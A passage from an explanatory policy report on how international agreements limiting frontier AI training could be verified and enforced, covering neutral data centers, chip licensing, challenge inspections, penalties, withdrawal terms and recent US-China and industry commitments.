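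The rule being verified largely determines how far down the table a verifier must go. Verifying a cap on chips requires only chip counts and a search for hidden chips. Verifying a halt on large training runs probably requires checking code and data, at least for a sample of the declared work, though the verifier does not have to see them directly.

### Answers without the evidence

Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem for warheads. An inspector wants to know whether an object is a real warhead, and the owner wants to hide its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that compares the object with a warhead both sides have already accepted as genuine, called a template. An information barrier limits what the inspector learns to the minimum needed to accept or reject the object. In the paper's design, the equipment never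 records the full neutron spectrum, so there is no detailed measurement to steal.

Confidential computing does something similar for data. Both sides read the program before it runs on one side's secret data, and the chip releases only the result and evidence of which program ran. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this by inspecting the code together and running it on private data from more than one organization. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing.

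Harack considers it good enough for commercial models but would not trust it with state secrets, because companies designed it for business customers rather than to withstand an attack by the United States or China. For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center. The rival states would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither could see the data inside.

### One check, step by step

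Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and the use of certain data about pathogens. A company declares a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that used no such data. The check could go as follows:

1. While the model trains, chips or network equipment that both states have inspected compute hashes of the code, the data and the checkpoints. The verifier receives the hashes, and the company keeps the files.
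2. After the run, the verifier picks ten of the 1,000 segments between checkpoints.
3. The company sends the files for those segments, along with the full data set, to the neutral data center in encrypted form. The verifier sends its tests, including a secret list of prohibited material.
4. The neutral machines hash the company's files and compare the results with the hashes from the run. If they differ, these are not the files that the company used.
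5. The machines rerun the ten segments, count the operations and search the data set for anything on the list.
6. Both states receive the same short verdict: whether the files matched, whether the run stayed under the limit and whether the data was clean.
7. The machines delete the files and the tests, and both states confirm the deletion.

Rerunning the ten segments takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can perform in about 42 hours. The neutral data center can therefore be much smaller than the ones it checks.

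The verifier has two reasons to keep its list secret. A company that knew the list could reword the forbidden documents until the search missed them, and a good list of dangerous facts about pathogens is itself dangerous. But a verifier could also design secret tests to extract the company's information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. To learn a secret numerical setting in the training code, for example, the verifier could ask whether it was above or below some value, halving the range each time. The agreement would have to limit how many answers the verifier gets and what kinds of question it may ask. Harack and colleagues also want researchers to develop ways to check that a private test does what its owner claims.

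By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has its joint technical body pass on everything it learns, so the United States and China would each collect a detailed file on the other's AI industry. Coe and Vaynman observe that a third party can remove the trade-off in principle, if it sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. In practice, both sides have to trust it to report honestly and keep spies out. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. A machine that deletes what it inspects has less to leak, provided nobody has tampered with it.

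### What remains unproven

Tampering is the biggest open problem. Harack and colleagues say that once a factory has made an advanced chip, nobody can check its entire structure without destroying it. If the neutral data center used American chips, China would worry that a hidden feature was copying its data, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

One answer is to avoid trusting any single chip. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system of network taps and a secure auditing facility that engineers could quickly add to existing data centers. Inspectors could protect both parts by repeating the computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation is correct without revealing the data, would replace the repetition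 if they become practical. Repetition is good at exposing a chip that gives false results, but it can't expose one that gives correct results and also stores a copy of the data, so the physical security of the building matters just as much.

That building would also attract thieves, possibly including a third state, because it would regularly receive some of the world's most valuable files from companies in rival countries. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral facilities in different countries so that the parties can get an independent second check, but each new facility is another place to attack.

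The method is also limited in scope. Harack and colleagues doubt that it alone can verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because data can enter and leave while the model is working. This gap matters more now that agents do much of their work on other computer systems.

Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to every implementation problem they identified, but expect states to be able to get around both chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack's team works, calls itself "cautious optimists" and thinks a verification system for highly sensitive work may take a few years of intense effort. A government should not hand over the weights of a military model based on that forecast, but the risk may already be acceptable for a company's training records.

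### Limits on place and time

Physical inspections can use simpler precautions. In managed access, the host restricts what inspectors can see, as long as they can still determine whether it is complying. Vaynman and Volpe give examples from conventional arms control. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go, and inspections under the INF Treaty ended after a set period.

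Inspectors could count AI chips under similar restrictions, following an agreed route with unrelated equipment covered. An operator would need days to move thousands of chips out of a building. Managed access is less useful for checking what the chips are doing, because the operator can stop a forbidden job in seconds, before the inspectors get inside.

Delay can also protect secrets. A developer could commit to its records today and open them after six months, when its rivals may have discovered the same methods. The delay must be shorter for larger clusters, because they can finish a forbidden run sooner. If a cluster needs ten months for the run, a three-month delay still leaves time to intervene. If the cluster is ten times as large and needs only one month, inspectors would discover the violation two months after the model was finished. Delay gives little protection to secrets that stay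 sensitive for a long time, such as a weakness in the design of a military base.

States can reduce the trade-off before any agreement exists by keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The nuclear deal with Iran relied on a similar separation. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend this omission as necessary to get a deal. A similar omission could be riskier for AI, because a military data center that inspectors never enter can train the same models as a civilian one.

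Harack and colleagues suggest a more speculative approach for military chips. Both sides would inspect a small data center inside a shipping container, seal it and fit it with sensors. The owner could then move it anywhere, and the container would use a network that hid its location to keep sending evidence that its chips were following the rules. If contact stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. Repairs would be inconvenient because opening the container breaks the seal. A rival might find the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing when the sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would make that harder. One version would limit these containers to inference and keep all major training in large data centers at known locations.

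### Software or inspectors?

A human inspector cannot promise to forget what they see. Harack argues that software is safer in this respect, since both sides can examine every byte of a program and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires. Software is also often better at the job. The Oxford initiative points out that without special tools, an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing, but may learn a good deal about the building.

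Software can apply only rules that someone has turned into code. It can count operations or search for a document, but it is less reliable at deciding whether an unfamiliar training method is a harmless improvement or an attempt to evade the agreement, or whether a mismatch came from fraud or a broken disk. Harack and colleagues leave governments to choose between fully automated checks and a system in which people examine the unclear cases.

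The second option seems better, but only if unclear cases are rare. In the earlier example, monthly tests at 500 sites produced 60 false alarms a year. If each one let foreign experts read the code, the automated system would protect very little. Much of the research on making tests more accurate therefore also helps protect secrets.

### Can better monitoring make a deal harder?

Daley doubts that technology alone can settle the matter, and tests the idea on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country must declare in advance any training run above a set size on covered chips, and failing to declare such a run or have it monitored is a breach. Companies keep records they cannot secretly alter. A jointly governed secretariat receives narrow extracts from these records, compares them with chip inventories and requests managed access if something looks wrong.

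Even these extracts could reveal a lot. A series of reports might show how often a company starts new experiments. Patterns of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, and store everything until better AI could interpret it.

Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the inspected state's fear. Better analysis helps the verifier detect violations, but it also helps spies, so it could leave less room for agreement.

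In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis lets a verifier reach τₘᵢₙ with less access, but it also reduces the access that the inspected state can safely grant. Whether a deal becomes easier depends on which effect is larger, and Daley does not measure either. The INF negotiations are some evidence that a verifier can come to demand less access while the inspected state becomes willing to grant more. The United States settled for narrower inspections than it had first demanded, and Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. But both sides could tell what a missile sensor would reveal, and it is much harder to tell what years of data center records would reveal.

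Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because an ideal version of their system would leak nothing beyond the verdict, removing the trade-off. A neutral data center would deal with several of Daley's examples, since a rival that receives only the word "compliant" each month cannot study chip failures. But the system cannot hide what the agreement requires a state to disclose. If a company must declare a large run before it starts, the rival learns when the run starts, however well the neutral data center protects the code.

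Daley's main proposal is compatible with that of Harack and colleagues. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the answer about compliance must be separable from everything else, and that the inspected state must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Daley says researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that a whole system could do so against a hostile state. The technical body should therefore test what repeated answers reveal when analysts combine them with other data. If skilled analysts could learn little about a company's plans from a year of monthly verdicts, Harack and colleagues' optimism would be much better supported than it is now.

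## How far must enforcement reach?

A verdict of "not compliant" helps only if the other parties can act on it. They may find that the chips are in a country that never joined, that the evidence has an innocent explanation, or that every available penalty would hurt them as much as it would hurt the violator.

### Countries that only host the chips

A country with no leading AI company can still matter for enforcement, because developers can rent its chips. Baker and colleagues point out that any state with large-scale compute could misuse it or rent it to someone who wants to break the rules. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company in a member state rents 10,000 H100s for five weeks in a country outside the agreement. Inspectors could account for every chip in the member state and still miss the run. Daley models an agreement between only the United States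 and China, but concedes that a real one would need other states that host chips and cloud services to cooperate.

A developer in an outside state could also rent chips from a cloud company inside the agreement. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts this.

Countries that are behind can also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They expect the United States and China to persuade nearly all other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning those that refuse. Baker and colleagues would also use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries.

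How many countries must join depends on the rule. Two governments can usefully warn each other about incidents even if no other country takes part, but a halt fails if one capable country stays out. The number also depends on the compute threshold. Few countries could gather enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but many could obtain the 1,000 H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls.

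### Whose breach is it?

Treaties bind governments, but companies train most AI models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each government to prevent forbidden research on its territory. It does not specify the penalties, but Scher suggests that national laws could include prison sentences.

When someone breaks the rules, the other parties must work out whether to blame the developer, the government or the cloud company that supplied the chips. Baker and colleagues would treat a cloud company's silence, like a government's, as a sign of complicity. If the company reports its customer, suspicion falls on the customer instead.

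If reporting a violation counts in a government's favor, a dishonest government could order a company to train a forbidden model and report the company once the model is finished. A report should count in a government's favor only if the government also stops the work and lets inspectors secure the weights. A small country might fail to report a violation because it lacks the experts to notice it. Help with monitoring would then make more sense than sanctions.

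It is harder to assign blame when chips go missing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a government could let chips "go missing" and deny involvement. They propose disabling the missing chips remotely, which would make assigning blame less urgent.

### From a question to a shutdown

Most alarms will not prove a breach, which is why Baker and colleagues want the response to grow more severe in steps. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s that draws too much power, there would be five:

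1. **Ask for clarification.** The operator may be able to show that a meter is faulty. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle many such questions quietly.
2. **Investigate the site.** The verifier checks more chips and records there and interviews more employees. This is expensive, so operators have a reason to keep their records in order. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a facility after an unclear finding.
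3. **Use more intrusive checks.** Automated tests could report more than a yes or no. If that fails, people could examine the evidence, starting with the operator's own employees and ending with foreign inspectors who read the code.
4. **Pause the cluster.** The operator switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This stops any violation on those chips but does nothing about hidden ones.
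5. **Impose part of a penalty.** The parties could apply a reduced penalty, or apply the full one with some probability. Otherwise a state could commit a series of violations and keep each one ambiguous.

Pausing this cluster costs $4.8 million a day at $2 an hour for each H100, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. They reserve pauses for extreme cases. Partial penalties sometimes punish honest states, so it seems best to keep them for repeated problems at the same operator.

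The order also works only if there is time to follow it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can request clarification through the treaty's Executive Council. If its doubts remain after 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent, it can ask for a special session of all the members. In 60 days, 100,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be safer to pause the largest clusters within days and investigate afterward, with compensation for operators who turn out to be innocent.

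Harack and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative to a pause. The hardware would encrypt a new model as it leaves the data center, and the developer could not use the model until the verifier released a key. If the verifier had questions after its checks, it could withhold the key while the chips carried on with other work. The developer would want to answer quickly because it had paid for a model it could not use. If the dispute were never resolved, the developer would have to train the model again.

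### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any facility in another member state. Scher notes that the other state has no right to refuse. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections for AI. Scher suggests a version in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approves search warrants.

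When Scher wrote in June 2026, nearly three decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had ever used its right to request a challenge inspection, although states had suspected violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied, but never requested an inspection. In April 2018 a coalition led by the United States carried out airstrikes on Syria in response to a suspected chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

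One likely reason for this reluctance is that a request amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim innocence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and can expect the accused to make a request in return. The convention's routine inspections, which require no accusation, have gone ahead throughout.

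An AI agreement could avoid some of this reluctance by giving each party a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year and expecting it to use them all. A lottery could choose some of the sites. An inspection would then not imply guilt, and a state with a real suspicion could use one of its ordinary inspections to investigate.

### Penalties between states

If a serious breach is clear, the simplest response is for the other parties to stop complying too. This requires no court or police, and it can deter a state that fears an unrestrained race. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals who each value winning such a race at about 1.5 times the current balance of power. Breaking the agreement first gives a state at most a 75 percent chance of winning. They find that a 10 percent chance of the race ending in catastrophe could be enough to keep both rivals in the agreement. A rough calculation shows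 why. If the current balance is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is hardly more than compliance. If a catastrophe is worse than defeat, as most governments would surely think, cheating is worth less than compliance. But the threat does little to deter a leader who sees no danger in the race. It also makes little sense against a small country, because the great powers would be abandoning their own limits to punish someone else.

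Sanctions work better against smaller countries than against the United States or China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model. A state that violates that treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN Security Council may impose sanctions. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so either could block sanctions against itself. Export controls also hurt a country that imports all its chips more than one that makes its own, and they do not affect chips that have already arrived.

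Other penalties depend on what the violator receives from the remaining parties. Baker and colleagues mention withdrawing security guarantees or a share in the benefits of AI. These penalties could work well against an ally but have no effect on a rival.

The last resort is force. Scher and colleagues would have the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence if other pressure failed, and Baker and colleagues list cyberattacks and physical attacks among the options. An attack can destroy a data center, but only if the attacker knows where it is, and copies of a finished model may survive elsewhere. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons could also start a war as bad as the disaster the attack was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues hope that penalties this harmful to both sides would deter violations and never be carried out.

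Finke considers a pessimistic case in which the great powers face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. If that is right, verification between them must be very reliable, because minor penalties deter violations only if detection is likely.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Hardware could enforce the rules before governments have agreed on how to respond to a violation. In one design, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid license, a digitally signed message that expires after a set time. To get a new one, the owner has to show that the chip has been used within the rules.

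Harack and colleagues explain that this reduces what the verifier has to establish later. If each large training run requires a license, the verifier checks the run before it starts and has less need to reconstruct it afterward. If chips also disable themselves when someone removes them from their expected setting, stealing them brings little benefit. Baker and colleagues add that a hidden cluster would soon become useless if its chips could not renew their licenses.

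These benefits apply only to chips that have the feature and resist tampering, and Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proofing a major unsolved problem. Inspectors would still have to find older chips and watch the factories. Harack and colleagues do not claim that built-in enforcement would be enough to make an agreement credible.

Aarne and Petrie consider a more ambitious design in which chips enforce a shared set of rules. A chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks, and it would accept new rules only if all or most member states had signed them. In theory, companies could then sell the chips freely with almost no tracking. But Aarne and Petrie expect that inspectors would still have to look for tampering, and that some rules would be impossible to program because the harm depends on how people use a result.

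Aarne and Petrie also conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced with locked chips. If inspectors catch one state cheating, the others can resume their work immediately, so the cheater gains only a small lead. With locked chips, a state that had secretly learned to break the locks could resume work while its rivals' chips stayed locked. It could even refuse to sign the rule change needed to unlock them. Locked chips would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie do not find that plausible at present.

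Cutting the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a fallback, is a cruder control. The operator of a monitored data center can switch off all the chips in the building from one point. This works with existing chips, but on foreign territory it still depends on the host government's cooperation.

### Who holds the switch?

Whoever can disable chips can abuse that power. A government could deny licenses to a company that criticized it. A foreign licensing body could shut down another country's businesses during a trade dispute, or its military computers before a war.

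The main safeguard that researchers propose is to require approval from several parties, but the voting rule matters a great deal. If *n* states can sign licenses and a chip needs *k* signatures, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 states to stop the chip by refusing. With five states, the possibilities include:

| Signatures needed | States that must refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Each state can protect itself and its friends |
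| 3 | 3 | A majority can shut down a minority's chips |
| 5 | 1 | Any state can shut down everyone's chips |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the first option, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough. This protects well against abuse, but if the United States and China can both issue licenses, neither can use them to punish the other, so the system would work mainly against missing chips and smaller states. Finke describes proposals closer to the last option, in which each party can halt the others' AI development by withholding its key. That would work against a great power, but it would also be very useful for blackmail, and neither government seems likely to accept it for chips that its hospitals or army depend on.

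Other safeguards limit what the switch can do. Aarne and Petrie would put these controls only on specialized AI chips, not personal devices. They also suggest guaranteeing that small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything, and that states could permanently approve certain work, such as inference on models already found to be safe. A hostile licensing body could then stop new training but not switch off those uses.

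Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the inspected state issues its own licenses from a few known chips, and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier learns which chips request licenses but cannot deny them one. Rivals could probably accept this version first, since it gives neither side a way to shut down the other's chips.

### Leaving the agreement

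An agreement also has to deal with a state that announces it is leaving. In a July 2026 study, Finke reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. Finke also considers seven possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit, and rates each for accuracy, verifiability, precedent and respect for sovereignty. The ratings are Finke's own judgments.

None of the treaties sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover how a single state can leave. Several let a state withdraw, with notice, if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision, and announced it again in 2003. Many governments still do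 not recognize that withdrawal. Before the New START nuclear treaty expired, Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and that states be able to leave after four months' notice. The notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

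Four months offers less protection if the threat comes from the departing state, because it already has data centers and can spend the notice period preparing code and data. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a month after its obligations end. The other parties could resume training at the same time, so the notice would mainly protect them from surprise.

If a state leaves the agreement, what happens to the chips depends on where they are. Harack and colleagues warn that the state might seize any equipment on its territory, which could include foreign-owned chips and a shared verification center. Licensed chips would stop working when their licenses ran out, unless the state could issue its own. Aarne and Petrie expect that if the chips enforced shared rules, the state would have to manufacture replacements, which would give the other states time to react.

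Models are harder to control because a state can keep copies of any weights it holds. The exception is an encrypted model whose key the verifier has not released.

Inspection rights would normally end with membership, so the agreement should state that they continue in full during a withdrawing state's notice period, when the temptation to cheat is greatest. Inspectors could use that time to do a final chip count and check old records. After the state leaves, it no longer has to produce those records, although the verifier still has their hashes.

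## Which combinations have been proposed, and which could start now?

Most of the complete proposals combine a limit on training with some way of tracking chips. They differ in how small a training run they try to catch, how much access inspectors get and what happens to a state that breaks the rules. Governments have made much vaguer promises, and some of the equipment the proposals need does not exist yet.

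### The strictest draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them have public weights. Governments cannot recall those models, but they could try to limit how much people improve them. The draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so a developer could not get under a limit by switching to less precise arithmetic.

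To get approval for a run, a developer would show the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree to the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. States would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. They would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

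Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster that small is slow. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent of peak speed, it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But it would pass the limit on further training of existing models in only 73 days. Inspectors would not monitor clusters this small, so that limit depends heavily on people obeying it or reporting violations.

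The 120 days are also a weakness. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 40 times the limit. The draft's commentary mentions a faster schedule, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30, but warns that stages give states more opportunity to hide chips. That concern is fair for small clusters, but the largest sites are hard to hide and the most dangerous to leave unmonitored.

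If one state suspects another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. A challenge inspection may follow. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours, and no country can face more than 20 such inspections a year. Penalties start with extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware and go up to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time.

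Under this procedure, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The veto would do little harm at declared sites, where inspectors already work, but it would let either state block inspections of hidden sites, which challenge inspections are supposed to find. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state cannot refuse an inspection, and an AI treaty would do better to copy that rule.

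### Other limits on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "pause button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above a compute limit. Chips would halt automatically when a run reached the limit, and cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. The paper cites the 10²⁵ FLOP figure used in other proposals but does not adopt a number. An expert panel would revise the limit using broad tests of ability, and would lower it when a model matched an earlier one with less compute. This ties the limit to real progress, but the panel could lower it only after someone had shown that a smaller run was enough.

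Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also includes *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Both proposals would require developer licenses, approval before training, chip registration and kill switches. *A Narrow Path* adds on-site inspectors and satellite surveillance. Aguirre relies more on cryptographic proof of what a training run did.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Access it demands | Response to a breach |
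|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²², and some research | Inspectors on site, code and data, a register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Explanation within five days, then inspections, sanctions and possibly force |
| The pause button | Training above a limit that experts revise | Chip tracking, customer checks, audits | Automatic halt, fines, seizure of chips |
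| *A Narrow Path* | Training without prior approval | Inspectors, a chip registry, satellite images | Kill switches |
| Aguirre | Training without prior approval | Cryptographic proof of training, a chip registry, reports of compute use | Kill switches |

In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither the pause button nor Aguirre's proposal has any measure for finding hidden chips.

Plan A, which shares some authors with the *AI 2027* scenario, would stretch the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan addresses hidden chips through a deal, described in *Introducing Plan A*, in which the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites it could audit, and China could be similarly confident about American chips.

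Whether 98.5 percent is enough depends on the size of the fleet. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the other 1.5 percent would be 30,000. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, but would need about three months for 10²⁶. Five American companies own roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, some of them abroad, and 1.5 percent of that is 210,000, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks. The same percentage would therefore give China far more reason to worry than the United States, and it would be too low for either country to enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

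Two other proposals focus more on the models themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold, covering their models, information security and management. The sample rules in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would require every AI system to pass a standard set of tests before anyone used it, including inside the company that made it. Unlike a limit on training alone, this requirement would cover the kind of internal use that went wrong in 2026.

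### Preparing before agreeing

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the United States and China could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, rather than starting from a draft treaty. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on November 24, and its 12 authors include both Chinese and Western researchers. They group the ways of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Of the methods discussed earlier, resident auditors seem to fit the first group, cryptographic commitments the second, and network taps the third.

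The paper also considers how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. This may be its most useful topic, because a device that only American engineers have examined will not reassure China, however well it works. Other Chinese writers favor technical checks too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University website, Dong calls for records that reveal tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. These are researchers' views, and Shih and colleagues say practical arrangements will need more testing and discussions with public authorities.

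The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a plan for the United States in response to a July 2026 letter. In the letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The institute does not think governments should slow that research yet, but it wants them to be able to do so selectively. With today's tools, it argues, a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers, so "pacing" the research could in practice mean pausing it.

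The plan mainly proposes that government, industry and philanthropy form a consortium to develop verification technology. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work in this field. Equipment is a large part of the problem, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million. The consortium would give researchers shared hardware, then build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify.

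It would also run a contest. Each team would get a small cluster, for example one under a megawatt, and the teams would make mock agreements about how to use the clusters. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another had cheated. This would be a much better test than having inventors evaluate their own devices. The plan would also have intelligence agencies try to defeat the pilot data center.

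The Institute for Progress also wants American intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute, partly because governments may need a deal before the new tools are ready. It recommends tighter controls on chip exports to China to extend the American lead, which it puts at about eight months, and so gain time and bargaining power. China could easily see those controls as a reason to keep its data centers closed. The institute cites the White House's assertion that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. If so, even a perfect inventory of chips in China would not have covered that training run.

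### What governments have promised

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Beijing announced it as an outcome of the May 2026 summit, at first without a matching statement from Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. After another summit in September, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

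The public accounts do not mention a definition of an incident, a deadline or access to company logs, so neither government could yet check whether the other was using the channel properly. A US bill, the FRONTIER Act, could fill part of this gap. According to the Institute for Progress, it would make developers report critical safety incidents to the US government within 72 hours, including those during internal use.

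Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither statement contains a rule that anyone could check. Bessent reported a more specific promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Checking that promise would take something like sealed logs from weapons, which neither side has offered.

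Six countries and ten companies have signed the Paris Call, a French-led declaration from November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Outside testers could confirm that a test took place, but they could not show that a company had broken its promise by skipping one, because the company could say that testing was not appropriate.

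Only the White House accord of September 29 provides for any checking. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On December 3, administration officials and the companies set dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal monitoring team by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls, and a board committee will "aim" to meet to review compliance.

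These dates make compliance with the accord easier to track, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the company chooses the auditor, which judges controls the company designed and sends its reports to the company's board. The accord also doesn't limit how much a company may train. If the companies published the auditors' findings, outsiders could judge whether the controls would have caught incidents like those of the summer, but a foreign government would still want its own evidence.

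### Objections to slowing down

The American government's main stated objection is the risk of falling behind. In early November Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Verification could address the concern about falling behind, because it would show whether China had slowed down too, but it would not address opposition to robust regulation itself.

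China mostly objects to other countries holding it back. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct them. This position makes China likely to ask whether a limit would preserve an American advantage, though it doesn't rule out mutual limits.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how hard it would be to satisfy both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, which would help China, since today's export controls deny it the best ones. But any sale of chipmaking equipment would need American consent, so China might depend on foreign chips for as long as the treaty lasted. A bargain of chips for inspections is at least imaginable, but it is hard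 to reconcile with the Institute for Progress plan, which would tighten export controls first.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari's April 2026 study rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale:

- **Currently deployable:** a working prototype or product exists.
- **Near-term:** engineers still have work to do, but it needs no fundamental research.
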